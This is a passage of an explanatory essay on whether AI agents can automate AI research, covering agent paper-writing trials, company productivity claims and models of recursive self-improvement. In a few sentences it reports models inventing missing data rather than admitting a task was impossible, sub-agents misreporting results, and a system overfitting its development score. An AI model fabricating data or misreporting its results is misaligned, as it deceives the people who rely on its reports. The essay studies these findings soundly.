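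Partway through, the system was producing versions that set records on its own development test without improving on the external one. It detected this and began to treat a very high development score as a warning sign. This is good evidence for the optimists, because recognising a misleading measure is part of research judgement. However, the system could detect the problem only because it had an external score for comparison, and people had set the goal.

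Reproducing published results also has a clear target. In a test called CORE-Bench, a model gets a paper's code and data and has to obtain the same results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI systems' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But Chen and colleagues cite another test, based on prize-winning machine-learning papers, on which AI systems were still far from reliable.

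### Research without a score

Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on questions with no automatic score. They chose two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

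An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with the task of writing a paper good enough for a leading conference. It had $3,000 to spend on the language model, additional credit for GPUs, and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results, having spent months on the same questions themselves.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They read the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers still clearly rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

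The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' own early approaches. The agents did worse once they ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and gave up on all of them within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no approach of this kind would work. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap", since a few failed attempts don't show that every attempt must fail.

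Both agents could submit their drafts to a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later did, including that the agents had hand-picked their examples. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither went back to look for a different approach, although both finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

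To check whether the model or the software around it was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software. This agent found better data but made no new contribution either. It spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly trying out ideas, and had little left to test its best one properly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written what they were reading. The agents also had no option to report that they had failed, which may have pushed them towards papers with negative results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The group includes Narayanan and Kapoor, who had objected to using games as a guide to real tasks. But AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* says the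 idea for the method came from co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute. Bias probably doesn't explain the result, because the papers had obvious faults. For example, both exceeded the conference's page limit, which is enough for rejection without review.

AI-written papers have sometimes done better in blind peer review. In 2025, one of three manuscripts by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold for a conference workshop. But papers are now easy to generate, and a developer can submit many and report only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted.

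The text of a paper can also make the research look better than it is. Chen and colleagues describe a study in which automated reviewers who saw only the manuscripts scored the best agent's papers about as highly as the average human submission. Reviewers who also examined the code and data found the papers weaker.

### Can a model learn research judgement?

Kirgis and colleagues think their results point to a generation-verification gap in AI research, because the AI reviewer recognised that the agents' two papers were weak but the agents couldn't write better ones. If the reviewer can tell good research from bad, its verdicts could be used as a reward for training. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Such a reviewer would be useless for training, because every attempt would get the same reward. Testing the AI reviewer on a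 mixture of strong and weak papers would show whether it can tell them apart.

Anthropic has tested a smaller part of research judgement, choosing what to do next in a research session. gentic.news reports that the best Claude model chose better than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a substantial improvement in a skill that people often call taste, though the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the model. Choosing the next step is also easier than deciding to restart a whole project, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study never did.

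Proposing ideas may be less of an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study in which AI-generated research ideas received high ratings compared with human ones, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents had reasonable first ideas. These findings suggest that agents are worse at responding to a failed idea than at proposing one. Training them to respond better would be slow, because the reward might come only after days of experiments and would apply to everything the agent had done in that time.

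Models also make serious mistakes when they interpret results. In simulated physics experiments that Chen and colleagues discuss, agents reached the correct answer but defended an explanation that their own data contradicted. A verifier that checked only the answer would have rewarded them. In another test, seven leading models all invented missing data instead of reporting that the task was impossible. Kirgis and colleagues found no such deception in their agents' final papers. Assistant agents misreported results five times, but the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught the error each time.

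### What the companies report

Outsiders can test a model on a benchmark, but they depend largely on what AI companies publish to learn how much a model speeds up work inside the company that built it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading.

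OpenAI announced the same month that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed people to intervene.

Other figures measure output. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated that Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much, according to gentic.news. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, gave estimates between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic also says that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but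 more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. Claude's success rate on the hardest open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, though a language model judged success.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's staff now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. This is an example of Amdahl's law: the gain from speeding up one part of a process is limited by that part's share of the total time. Suppose coding takes 40% of a research project's time, and AI makes it 52 times as fast. The project then takes 0.6 + 0.4 / 52, or about 0.61, of the original time, so it is only about 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would be only about 1.67 times as fast.

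### Is the feedback strong enough?

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine more intelligent than any human could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would then certainly follow. Cunningham and colleagues reply that it might not, even if AI did all the research, because each improvement can make the next one harder to find. They ask whether AI progress could keep speeding up with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, this happens if

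r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve relative to growth in research effort. The second term, e, is how much one extra point of AI capability adds to research effort, and c is how many points of capability better algorithms bring. The points come from an Epoch AI capability index that combines many benchmarks.

They estimate r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate c at 6.5, based on how scores rise with computing power. So e must be greater than 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra point on the index would have to make research about 15% more productive.

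To see how close companies are to this threshold, Cunningham and colleagues use the Anthropic poll. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. If productivity really had quadrupled over those 16 points, each point would have added about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ ≈ 4. They conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

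This conclusion depends heavily on uncertain numbers. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithms have become ten times as efficient each year, not three. With that figure and everything else unchanged, r would be ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1, and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% from the poll. But research effort may have grown much faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI, for example, says that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

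In a theoretical paper, Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar condition that also covers what happens between a discovery and its use. His reproduction number is

R = χa / σ,

where a is how much a gain in capability could raise research productivity, χ is the share of this benefit that survives testing and makes it into the next system, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. If R is above 1, each gain leads to a larger one. Suppose a is 0.20, χ is 0.5 and σ is 0.12. R is then about 0.83, and gains fade. If the company gets better at testing and using what its models produce, so that χ rises to 0.7, R becomes about 1.17, even though the models are no more capable.

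In Burtsev's model, more chips or researchers can speed up progress without changing R, so fast progress is poor evidence that AI is driving its own improvement. The time needed to develop each new system also limits growth, because a gain can grow by at most a factor of R per development cycle. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes six months, a gain can grow by at most 44% a year. If progress keeps getting harder, R eventually drops below 1 again, so a period of acceleration may end by itself.

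### How much does AI research resemble Go?

People who think AI can soon take over its own development point out that AI research has more measurable targets than most sciences, such as how fast a program runs, how well a model predicts text or how many problems it solves. Sceptics answer that these scores are proxies for what people want from a model, whereas winning at Go is the goal itself. A-Evolve-Training shows that a system can sometimes detect when a proxy has stopped working, but the system needed a second, more trustworthy measure to do so. Nobody has such a measure that a computer can apply to qualities like good judgement.

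Some AI experiments need no new external data. A training run on fixed data is a computation, so comparing two training methods on the same text is closer to a game of Go than to a drug trial. Some sceptics are therefore only partly right when they say that AI research can't be a closed loop because every real experiment brings in external data. Finding out whether a model helps a doctor make better decisions does require new observations. So does collecting better training data, which the researcher Beren Millidge considers the source of most progress in algorithms.

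The larger difference from Go is the cost of each attempt. If the 4.9 million games of AlphaGo Zero's first run had been experiments at $1,000 each, they would have cost $4.9 billion. Small experiments are cheaper, but they can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms for pretraining have improved by a factor of about 2.5 per year for the largest models but only 1.5 for small ones. Some of the most valuable ideas may therefore show little benefit until someone pays to test them at large scale.

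The cost of testing ideas also matters for the objection that the checkable parts of research aren't the bottleneck. Proponents can reply that many quick attempts may make up for poor judgement. Suppose one in 5 of an experienced researcher's ideas works, but only one in 50 of an agent's. The agent can find as many good ideas as the researcher by running ten times as many tests. This is easy if a test takes a few minutes on one chip. But if each test costs $1 million, finding ten good ideas costs $50 million with the researcher's judgement and $500 million with the agent's.

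It is still unclear whether more AI researchers can make up for limited computing power. Chen and colleagues describe a study by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who used data from four leading AI companies. Extra research labour can replace computing power in one version of their model, but not in another that accounts for the growing size of experiments at the leading companies.

Automating the checkable parts could still have large effects. The Decoder describes a scenario in which people keep setting the direction but a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or more. Anthropic sees itself on this path. The scenario could happen even if the model lacked good research taste, as long as it did nearly everything else and people could keep up with the decisions left to them.

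Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to speed up first in narrow areas such as software, games and mathematics than across AI's abilities as a whole. AI might rapidly improve algorithms that are easy to test, while those that are hard to test hold back overall progress. If two necessary parts of training each account for half the cost, making one free only halves the total. But a system that is good only at narrow work might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples. Progress could then spread to fields where checks are slow and data are scarce.
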